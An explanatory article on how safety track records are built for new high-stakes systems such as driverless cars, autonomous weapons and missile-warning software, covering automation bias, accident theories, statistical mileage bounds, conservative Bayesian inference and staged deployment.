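# How a Safety Track Record Is Built for New High-Stakes AI Systems

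## Why a capable system can still be unsafe when it is new

A safety track record documents how much people have used a system, under what conditions, and what went wrong. Airliners and nuclear reactors have records that go back decades. A new AI system has almost none, so even if it performs well in tests, it carries a risk that its scores do not measure. The lack of a record matters most where one failure can kill people, as with driverless cars, weapons that choose their own targets, or software that watches for missile launches. Developers, regulators and armed forces build this record from tests, fleet mileage, accident investigations, limited releases, incident reports and audits.

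### Capability, reliability and failure rates

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, as measured by benchmarks or demonstrations. Reliability is how consistently the system does what its users require under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering. It examines whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes when conditions shift and can recognise when it is likely to fail, as well as how bad its failures are. A highly capable system can lack any of these qualities, and a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. Among the AI agents the paper measured, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

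A mishap is an event that causes harm or serious damage, and a near miss is one that could have done so but did not. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles, flight hours or decisions. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, or the underlying probability that this ratio estimates. A failure rate applies only to particular operating conditions, meaning the settings, tasks and users that the designers intended and that the record covers. For example, a car that has driven only in dry suburbs has no record in snow, even if it has never failed.

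Suppose two programs classify radar tracks for an air-defence crew, and each gets 99% of them right. Over 10,000 tracks, each makes 100 errors. Program A marks 99 birds or patches of clutter as "unknown", so the crew has to look again, and marks one friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. Program B makes 80 of the harmless errors and marks 20 friendly aircraft as missiles. Although the programs are equally accurate, B makes a severe error on 1 track in 500 and A on 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who tested both on 100 tracks would most likely see no severe error from either.

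Program A is not obviously safe either, since it would mistake about 100 friendly aircraft for missiles over a million tracks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, uses the same error rate. Policymakers might reasonably approve a weapon if they heard that it was 99.99% safe, even though in a major campaign it could encounter friendly forces millions of times and attack them hundreds of times.

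### Uncertain risk and higher risk

Calling a new system risky can mean that nobody knows its failure rate, or that its failure rate is higher now than it will be later. People often confuse these two claims, which have different remedies. If a machine never changed or wore out, and its operators never changed how they ran it, its failure rate would be the same on the first day as in the tenth year. Ten years of records would only show its owners what that rate was.

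NASA did not know how likely it was to lose a Space Shuttle. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, he found that estimates within NASA ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which, as Scharre notes, suggests that the engineers were closer.

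That sort of uncertainty affects planning even if the true rate turns out to be low. A planner who gave even odds to Feynman's two extremes would have to work with a rate of about 1 in 200, because the pessimistic figure accounts for nearly all of the average. More flights could change that estimate a lot without any change to the vehicle, but to lower the true rate, someone has to find and fix a fault, retrain a crew or rewrite a procedure.

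Engineers often illustrate the claim that new systems are riskier with a "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate starts high, falls and levels off, then climbs again as parts wear out. Lochbaum (2015), in *The Bathtub Curve, Nuclear Safety, and Run-to-Failure*, attributes the early failures to flawed materials, assembly errors and users' mistakes with an unfamiliar product. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the campaign group that published the piece, applies the curve to reactors. Its *Nuclear Plant Aging* places the partial meltdowns at Fermi 1 and Three Mile Island and the explosive power surge at Chernobyl in the plants' break-in phase. These accidents suggest that new reactors are riskier, but to compare failure rates one would also need to know how many years reactors have operated in each phase.

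### How inexperience raises the failure rate

The higher-risk claim needs a mechanism, and there are at least three.

A new system can contain faults that stay hidden until a rare condition triggers them. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everybody knew about the date line, but the testers had not found out what the software would do there. Scharre gives error rates of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after the most rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the best of those rates it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most will never matter, but nobody can say in advance which ones will, and operation reveals some that testing missed. Each error that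 engineers find and fix properly reduces the risk for every aircraft that gets the correction.

Operators do not yet know when to trust a new system. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Army researchers saw it in the crews of the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did worse on a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were overconfident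 in it and more likely to show automation bias.

Misplaced distrust can also kill, and it is not always easy to tell afterwards whether an accident came from too much trust or too little. Horowitz cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case of pilots believing the autopilot over their own training, while Scharre cites it as a case of trusting automation too little. The airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots then stalled an aircraft that had been flying normally, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre's reading fits this sequence better, because the autopilot was already off when the pilots began making mistakes.

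The organisation using a new system also has to adapt its procedures, training and maintenance. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review, quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators proficient with older equipment. Software can meet every written requirement and still contribute to a collision like this, because the requirements left out what the crew already knew and how they worked.

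Some of these risks remain as a system ages. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), cites a National Academies review of decades of research in which people overseeing automation lost manual skills and performed poorly when they had to step in. Because skills fade over years of smooth running, an operator may handle a failure less well in the fifth year than in the first. HFES, a professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, wants Congress to bar AI from critical uses until developers have tested both whether the AI performs accurately and whether people can detect and respond to its errors.

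### Scharre on the risk of autonomous weapons

Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets on its own, works properly and lawfully under most conditions and may well outperform humans under normal ones. The remaining question is what happens outside those conditions.

To control an autonomous weapon, operators must be able to predict where it will fail, so that they can keep it out of those situations, and to correct it when it does fail. Complexity makes failures harder to predict, and full autonomy removes the operators' ability to correct them. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a human steps in. It depends on what the system is armed with, how fast it acts, how far it can reach and how long correction takes.

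Anti-radar weapons show how much the harm from a fault depends on a system's design. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one radar. A hypothetical autonomous drone with the same seeker could roam for 8 to 24 hours and keep firing until it ran out of missiles. If all three had a fault that made them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the HARM might hit one wrong target, while the drone could hit many. Every drone of that type would also have the fault. People make terrible mistakes in war too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

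Much of the danger from an autonomous weapon does not depend on whether it is new. A drone with thirty years of service would still carry a full load of ammunition and have no human to stop it. Inexperience makes failures harder to predict, because the less a force has used a weapon, the less its operators know about the conditions in which it stops working. This is a particular problem for weapons because the conditions that matter most include an enemy trying to deceive or hack them. A weapon could spend decades in peacetime service and still be untested against such an enemy.

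### Horowitz on confidence and effectiveness

Operators can only be cautious about limits they believe a system has. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes how trust in a military technology changes over its life cycle. Early on, users overestimate its effectiveness, and those who see it as a complete solution stop looking for its errors. Later the technology improves but confidence falls, perhaps after accidents, and people trust it less than they should. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. With knowledge and experience, users' expectations come to match the technology's performance, which he calls calibration.

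On this account, the greatest danger arises when people are enthusiastic enough to field an algorithm that still has serious safety and reliability problems. Horowitz worries about missile warning in particular. There is no large body of data on real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a detection algorithm on simulated ones, and an overconfident watch officer might defer to it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did not defer when a new computer system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, suspected the system, and correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz allows that a little distrust may therefore be worth keeping even when an algorithm works well.

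Too much distrust can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though mature breech-loaders and repeaters were available, which probably hurt their army's performance. Horowitz presents the life cycle as a notional model, and some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a hype phase. The model is more useful for warning when to expect automation bias than for forecasting what will happen with any one system.

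### Whether experience makes complex systems safe

How much should anyone expect operating experience to help? Two schools of thought about accidents give different answers.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. A pressure-relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity makes parts interact in ways nobody foresees,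 and tight coupling lets one failure spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, since they also add complexity.

On this view, experience removes the faults people have already met, but the next disaster comes from a new combination of faults. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says in its summary of Perrow's book that a major accident in such systems becomes more probable over time, whatever steps people take. This can be true even if the failure rate holds steady or falls slowly, because the chance of having had at least one accident rises with every year of use. Perrow accepted that trying harder to reduce failures would "help a great deal", but thought it would still not be enough for some systems.

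High reliability theory came from studies of organisations that ran hazardous operations for long periods with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. Its proponents credit preoccupation with failure, attention to front-line operations, deference to the people who know the equipment, and constant learning. *High reliability organizations* (2019) includes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary that well-designed and well-managed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties". Experience is very valuable here, but only to an organisation that studies its near misses and changes what it does. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction, and as of 2003 had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Scharre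 doubts that many militaries could apply the same rigour to all their autonomous weapons.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rightly criticise both camps. They find no agreed way to decide whether a plane crash would prove Perrow right or whether the long fall in crashes proves the optimists right. Perrow classed aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners have a remarkably low accident rate. Air traffic control, the optimists' favourite example, supports their view no better. Leveson and colleagues attribute its safety largely to designers who made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft that leave time to correct a mistake. Risk depends on the design of the particular system, so it can't be judged from general claims about complexity or good habits.

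Ding traces some of the risk to the years before a system enters service. One study of military aviation mishaps estimated that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage. Military software projects often hear from operators only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Crews may then learn exactly what is wrong with a system but keep using it, so their experience reduces the uncertainty without reducing the risk.

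### When the new system is safer from the first day

A new system may fail more often now than it will in five years and still fail less often than the system it replaces, so a higher early failure rate isn't enough reason to keep the old one. Human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States when Scharre wrote. Suppose they cause 20 serious crashes over some distance, while a new automated driver causes 12 at first and 8 once its makers have fixed the early faults. Waiting until the new driver gets down to 8 means accepting 20 in the meantime. The makers may also be unable to find some of those faults until the system is in use. This is a strong objection to waiting, and it may be correct for many systems.

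To tell whether a new system is safer than the old one, an evaluator needs failure rates for both, measured over the same kind of exposure, in the same operating conditions, and with the same definition of a serious mishap. The rates should describe the system as people actually use it, including the effects of automation bias (the tendency to trust automated output too much), because even an excellent aid can leave its user worse off. There must be enough exposure to estimate the rate of severe failures, which are rare. The evaluator also has to look separately for faults that every copy shares, because an average over millions of uneventful miles will not reveal a fleet-wide failure that has not happened yet.

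Much of the evidence needed to compare a self-driving car with human drivers is obtainable, because people drive enormous distances and crashes leave records. Most of the equivalent evidence is unavailable for a missile-warning algorithm. Its operators can count false alarms, but they have no record of real nuclear missile attacks on which to compare it with the people and sensors it would replace.

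## How much trouble-free operation it takes to support a safety claim

Even where exposure is easy to count, as with driving, an evaluator has to decide how much is enough. The simplest case is a system that has never failed. Its record is consistent with a failure rate of zero, but also with a range of higher rates, and that range shrinks as people use the system more without a failure.

### The 3/n rule

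If a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of its other uses, the probability that it completes n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails one time in ten therefore has about a 35% chance of completing ten uses without a failure, so ten failure-free uses are weak evidence against a failure rate of 10%.

A confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the observed record does not rule out at a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, an evaluator rules out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

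(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3. The bound after n clean uses is therefore about 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 3/p clean uses to support a bound of p.

The shortcut is rough for ten clean runs, giving 30% where the exact equation gives 25.9%. Either way, a developer who shows a product working ten times in a row has not ruled out that it fails on one use in four. A hundred clean runs lower the bound to about 3% and a thousand lower it to 0.3%, so lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many clean runs.

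The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a record this good. If 100 developers each tested a system with a failure rate right at the bound, about five of them would get a clean record by luck. The 95% is not the probability that a system that passed is safe. That probability also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

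### Kalra and Paddock on driving

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The familiar argument about test mileage comes from this study, which used human drivers as the benchmark. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one use, p is 0.0000000109, and 3/p is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars would need six weeks, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

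If a death occurs during the test, the evaluator needs more miles, enough that a car with the human death rate would have had no more than a 5% chance of so few deaths. If m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the chance of at most one death is e^(−m) × (1 + m). Setting this to 5% gives m = 4.74, or about 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths gives m = 6.30, or about 578 million miles. The evaluator should set the mileage and the number of deaths allowed before the test begins, because a developer who can keep extending the test until the car passes has several chances to pass by luck.

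275 million miles is also the minimum for any car to pass, and many good cars would need to drive further. A car 20% safer than human drivers would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car ten times safer would have a 74% chance.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car with a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would have to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating that it is safer, and about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. The 100 cars in their calculation would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Both distances allow for some deaths. Over 11 billion miles, about 124 deaths would be expected with human drivers and about 99 with the safer car, and the test has to detect that difference.

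The same calculations are much less daunting for events that happen more often:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a record with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

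A developer can therefore estimate a car's crash rate long before it can estimate the car's fatality rate. But a car could have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still have more fatal ones, so a low crash rate does not show that the car causes fewer deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", but they were writing about the fleets of 2016 and about proving safety before public release. Fleets have since grown (Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, and many times that since), so they can now cover the smaller distances in the table. However, most of the additional miles come from carrying passengers, which exposes the public to the risk that the test was supposed to measure before release.

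The human benchmark is less exact than it looks in the calculation. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles, so a driverless car might be safer than one year's drivers but less safe than a later year's. The 1.09 also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out lowers the benchmark and raises the mileage needed to support a safety claim. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, and they note that allowing for its uncertainty would raise the mileage needed for every comparison.

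### Targets that no test could reach

Cars are a fairly easy case because human drivers kill people often enough to set a measurable standard. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, an evaluator would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to support that claim. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for roughly 340,000 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would have to fly nonstop for roughly 340 years.

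Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that operating complex software before deployment could not show that it met such a target. They did not dismiss the target itself. Even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

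A Bayesian calculation starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for some number of hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same number again. To give even odds on a billion hours, this observer would have to watch a billion. Someone who tests for only a thousand hours and wants even odds on a million must already expect close to a million before the test begins.

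Finding and fixing faults does not get around this. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times the new average. Engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

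Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They fitted a trend to one program's failure rate as its developers removed bugs, then extended it to the rate that a flight-control system would need. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident that it had not, except another long run without failures.

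Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument is about what anyone can justifiably claim about a system's reliability before it is installed. They accept that some complex products have turned out to be extremely reliable, such as the Bell system's telephone switches. But engineers learned how reliable those switches were from the combined operation of very many installed copies.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other authors have often read their earlier paper that way. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can collect. Cheap computing has moved it by letting developers run enormous numbers of simulated tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulator resembles real use and whether the software that checks the results detects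 every failure.

A designer can also build a system so that its safety doesn't depend on an extreme claim. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, as the 1993 paper described them, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software was better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more protection had to get it from separate, redundant mechanisms. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but feasible test programme.

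### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n rule does not account for anything the developers knew before the test. A car whose emergency braking system has been separately verified needs the same 275 million miles as a car without that evidence. Bayesian methods can include such knowledge, but they usually require an assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so assessors tend to choose a probability distribution that is convenient to work with. This choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can determine the result when a system has failed once or never.

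Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor needs to give only a partial prior, such as 90% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any of them gives when combined with the road record.

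For a clean record, the least favourable distribution has only two points. It puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the remaining 10% at the lowest rate the assessor wants to rule out, because among unsafe cars, one that only just fails the claim is the most likely to produce a clean record.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the claim is that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, and the engineering goal is a death rate 100 times lower. The assessor starts 90% confident that the car meets the goal, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose the car then drives 69 million miles without a death. The chance of this is about 99% for a car that meets the goal and about 47% for a car with the human death rate, so the record is 2.11 times as likely if the car meets the goal. Multiplying 9 by 2.11 gives odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The classical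 method requires 275 million miles to reach 95% confidence.

Most of the final 95% confidence came from the assessor's initial 90%. A car no safer than a human driver has almost an even chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so the road test adds little. By the same formula, an assessor who began at 50% would need about 273 million miles without a death to reach 95%, and one who began at 95% would need none. Zhao and colleagues found that starting at 10% raises the figure to 476 million. The method makes conservative assumptions only about what the assessor did not specify, so if the initial 90% is wrong, the result will be wrong too.

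A death also raises the requirement much more under this method. The formula includes a floor, the lowest death rate any car could have, since tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the least favourable distribution moves the 90% from the goal down to the floor, where the death counts heavily against the car because one that good would almost never kill anyone. Putting one death into the formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical method. With a floor of one death in 10¹² miles, it would be about 920 million. An assessor who uses the method after an accident should therefore have a good reason for the floor they choose.

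### Where prior confidence could come from

An assessor could get to 90% in several ways. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, formal verification of parts of the system, and the history of similar products. To use that history, the assessor would ask what fraction of systems that passed the same checks later proved free of dangerous faults.

A development method needs a long record of success to support a strong claim about its next product. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about the method and then sees it succeed n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give only 90%. Success here means that a product met its extreme target, which takes a great deal of operation to establish. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing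 way to measure similarity between software projects.

Machine learning makes all of this harder. In conventional software, engineers work from requirements to a design to code, and they can check each step against the one before. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, so engineers can't check it this way. Researchers are working on ways to verify networks directly, but Zhao and colleagues judged that nobody could yet prove a driving system's design correct.

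They see more promise in giving the car a separate safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and has a simple task, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by established methods, and strong prior confidence in it could carry over to the whole car. This seems right, but it is much easier to verify that a subsystem can stop a car than that it will recognise every situation in which the car should stop. The subsystem's success also depends on which mistakes the main driving software makes, and those change whenever the developers retrain that software.

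### When the assumptions fail

All of these mileages are based on the assumptions that each mile is a separate trial, that the failure rate stays constant, and that somebody records every failure. None of these assumptions is exactly true, and the resulting errors can be large.

Imagine a software fault that appears only on 29 February. A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks of summer without triggering it, and then every car could fail on the same morning. The miles are not independent tests for that fault, because the cars all run the same software on the same dates. Less extreme cases of dependence are common. A control system may receive several difficult inputs in a row, or one error may corrupt its internal state and make the next error more likely.

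*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor is unsure whether test results are independent. In one example, the assessor starts 75% confident that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. If the tests are independent, every test without a failure adds confidence. If the assessor allows some chance that results cluster, the conservative estimate of confidence rises at first and then falls. After a long enough run without failures, the assessor can no longer dismiss the possibility that the tests were too easy or that the checking software was missing failures.

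The figure is a worst case. A fall in it means that at some point more of the same testing stops helping, not that each extra success makes the software more dangerous. The assessor would then do better to vary the tests or inspect the checker. Where software is simple enough that it might contain no faults, Salako and Zhao found that confidence levels off instead of falling. If an assessor is 70% sure the software has no faults and gives clustering a 10% chance, worst-case confidence could never get much above 87.5%.

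The failure rate will also change if the developers update the system while collecting the record. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only the last 30 million with its current software. If the assessor cannot show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, only those 30 million miles count, and the bound is about 10 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly nine times the human rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier data on deaths may also become obsolete if a death leads to a redesign.

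A falling rate of minor failures can't replace a record of trouble-free operation. Test drivers in driverless cars take over less often as the software improves, and developers have to report these takeovers. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this trend as a measure of safety. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and some dangers go unnoticed. Drivers may also take over less often because they become less alert as the car improves. Even a real downward trend doesn't rule out that the latest update made the car less safe.

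Missing records can be just as misleading. If a log catches only half of all failures, a log with no failures must cover twice as many uses to support the same bound. Investigators rarely miss a road death, but less serious crashes often go unrecorded. Kalra and Paddock cite 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, against an estimated true figure of 382. If a driverless fleet logs every minor collision, comparing it with the reported figure will make it look worse than it is. A developer whose sensors miss some of its cars' collisions will overestimate their safety.

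### Records that leave out the type of failure

A log can contain every failure and still lack the detail an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that watches a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm, which interrupts a safe manoeuvre, or miss a danger, which lets an unsafe one go ahead. The paper compares an assessor who knows how many errors of each kind the monitor has made with one who knows only the total.

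Until the monitor makes an error, the two assessors need the same amount of error-free operation, because there is nothing to classify. After one error, the amounts they need can differ greatly. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence in the original claim, the assessor with the detailed log needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions, about a thousand times as many as the assessor with the coarse log would think necessary.

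Knowing more can leave the first assessor less confident. If good monitors of this type make a few false alarms but almost never miss a danger, one missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. A log that lists only "one failure" leaves out that evidence, because the failure might have been an ordinary false alarm. The second assessor may therefore be too optimistic even when carefully using a conservative method.

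In another version, the first assessor has evidence for a minimum overall error rate but not for a minimum rate of each kind of error. After a single failure, no amount of further clean operation restores any confidence. This is largely because the method is so severe that it lets the most sceptical assessor believe a good monitor would essentially never make the error this one just made. With evidence that even the best monitors occasionally make both kinds of error, the amount of clean operation required becomes finite again, though it may still be enormous. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not connect them to actual crash rates.

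They offer a safe way to use logs that don't record the type of each failure. If such a log shows two failures, the assessor repeats the calculation for two false alarms, for two missed dangers and for one of each, and reports the lowest confidence of the three. This corrects the optimism, but the claim still covers both kinds of error combined. A false alarm may only make the car brake unnecessarily, while a missed danger can kill someone. An assessor who wants a separate bound on missed dangers needs a log that identifies them.

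## How far a record carries over to wider use, new software or new settings

The calculations so far concern one version of a system, used in one way. But before long, developers usually deploy more copies, update the software or move into new settings, and each time someone has to judge how far the old record still applies.

### Predicting the next period

Staged deployment means starting with limited use and expanding it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. It is common practice, but operators usually decide by intuition how fast to expand. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, offer a way to calculate the pace. They estimate the chance of a mishap over a limited period ahead, such as the next few months, instead of trying to prove a tiny failure rate over a self-driving car's whole lifetime. This takes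 much less evidence because the shorter period involves much less driving.

The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have one, it causes a mishap with some unknown probability q on each use. After n uses without a mishap, the chance of getting through m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance that the record is clean so far and stays clean through the next period. Since nobody knows q, the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest probability, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that no other assumption about the faulty case gives a lower probability.

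Suppose a driverless shuttle has made 1,000 trips without a mishap, its operator wants to run 1,000 more, and P is 90%. The worst value of q is about 1 in 1,400. A shuttle with a much higher q, such as 1 in 10, would almost certainly have had a mishap already, and one with a much lower q, such as 1 in a million, would very probably complete the next 1,000 trips safely too. At 1 in 1,400, a shuttle has a 49% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a mishap and a 24% chance of completing 2,000. Putting these into the formula gives 0.924 divided by 0.949, so the operator can be at least 97.4% confident that the next 1,000 trips will be free of mishaps. If P were only 50%, the operator could be at least 82.8% confident.

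The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of future use to past use. Bishop and colleagues call the furthest an operator can go at a chosen level of confidence the "confidence horizon". For 95% confidence, they give these values:

| Horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed (P) | Horizon as a multiple of past calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
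| 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 95% | 9 |

In the last row, almost all the confidence comes from P. The record is much more useful over short horizons.

Regulators approve airliners that nobody has shown to meet the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, while a successful type eventually makes 100 million or more. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives an argument that may explain how approval can still be reasonable. It argues that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. The paper offers this as a theory of what certifiers already do, and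 proposes asking them whether they find it plausible.

### Why a growing fleet uses up the horizon faster

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. Suppose a manufacturer adds 100 cars a month. After a year the fleet has averaged 600 cars and accumulated 7,200 car-months. If P is 90%, the horizon in the table is three times that, or 21,600 more car-months. A constant fleet of 600 cars would take three years to reach it. The growing fleet takes one year, because it grows from 1,200 to 2,400 cars during that year. If the manufacturer stopped adding cars at 1,200, the fleet would take 18 months.

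The horizon keeps moving forward while the record stays clean, so a steadily growing fleet never reaches it, but a sudden expansion can shorten it sharply. Bishop and colleagues describe a fleet of five vehicles on a closed site that runs for two years before its owner starts adding ten vehicles a month. Under their assumptions, this expansion cuts the horizon from ten years to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year would keep it above 15 months. An owner can therefore limit the risk by choosing how fast to expand, even without knowing the failure rate.

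This argument needs a believable value for P, the confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. An assessor might have good grounds for such confidence in a simple system that stops a mining truck when something is in its way, but nobody could say the same of a car in city traffic. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues replace "no dangerous faults" with a very low mishap rate, a change that makes little difference over short distances. In their example, the operator is 80% confident that a car has no more than one mishap per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the test period will pass without one. The operator runs one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. Those 13 car-months support another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars.

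If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, the shortcut works for about the first 100 car-months, or 1 million kilometres. Even a car exactly at the assumed rate would have a 1% chance of a mishap over that distance, and the chance grows as the fleet drives further. Beyond that point, the operator needs a fuller calculation and better evidence about the car.

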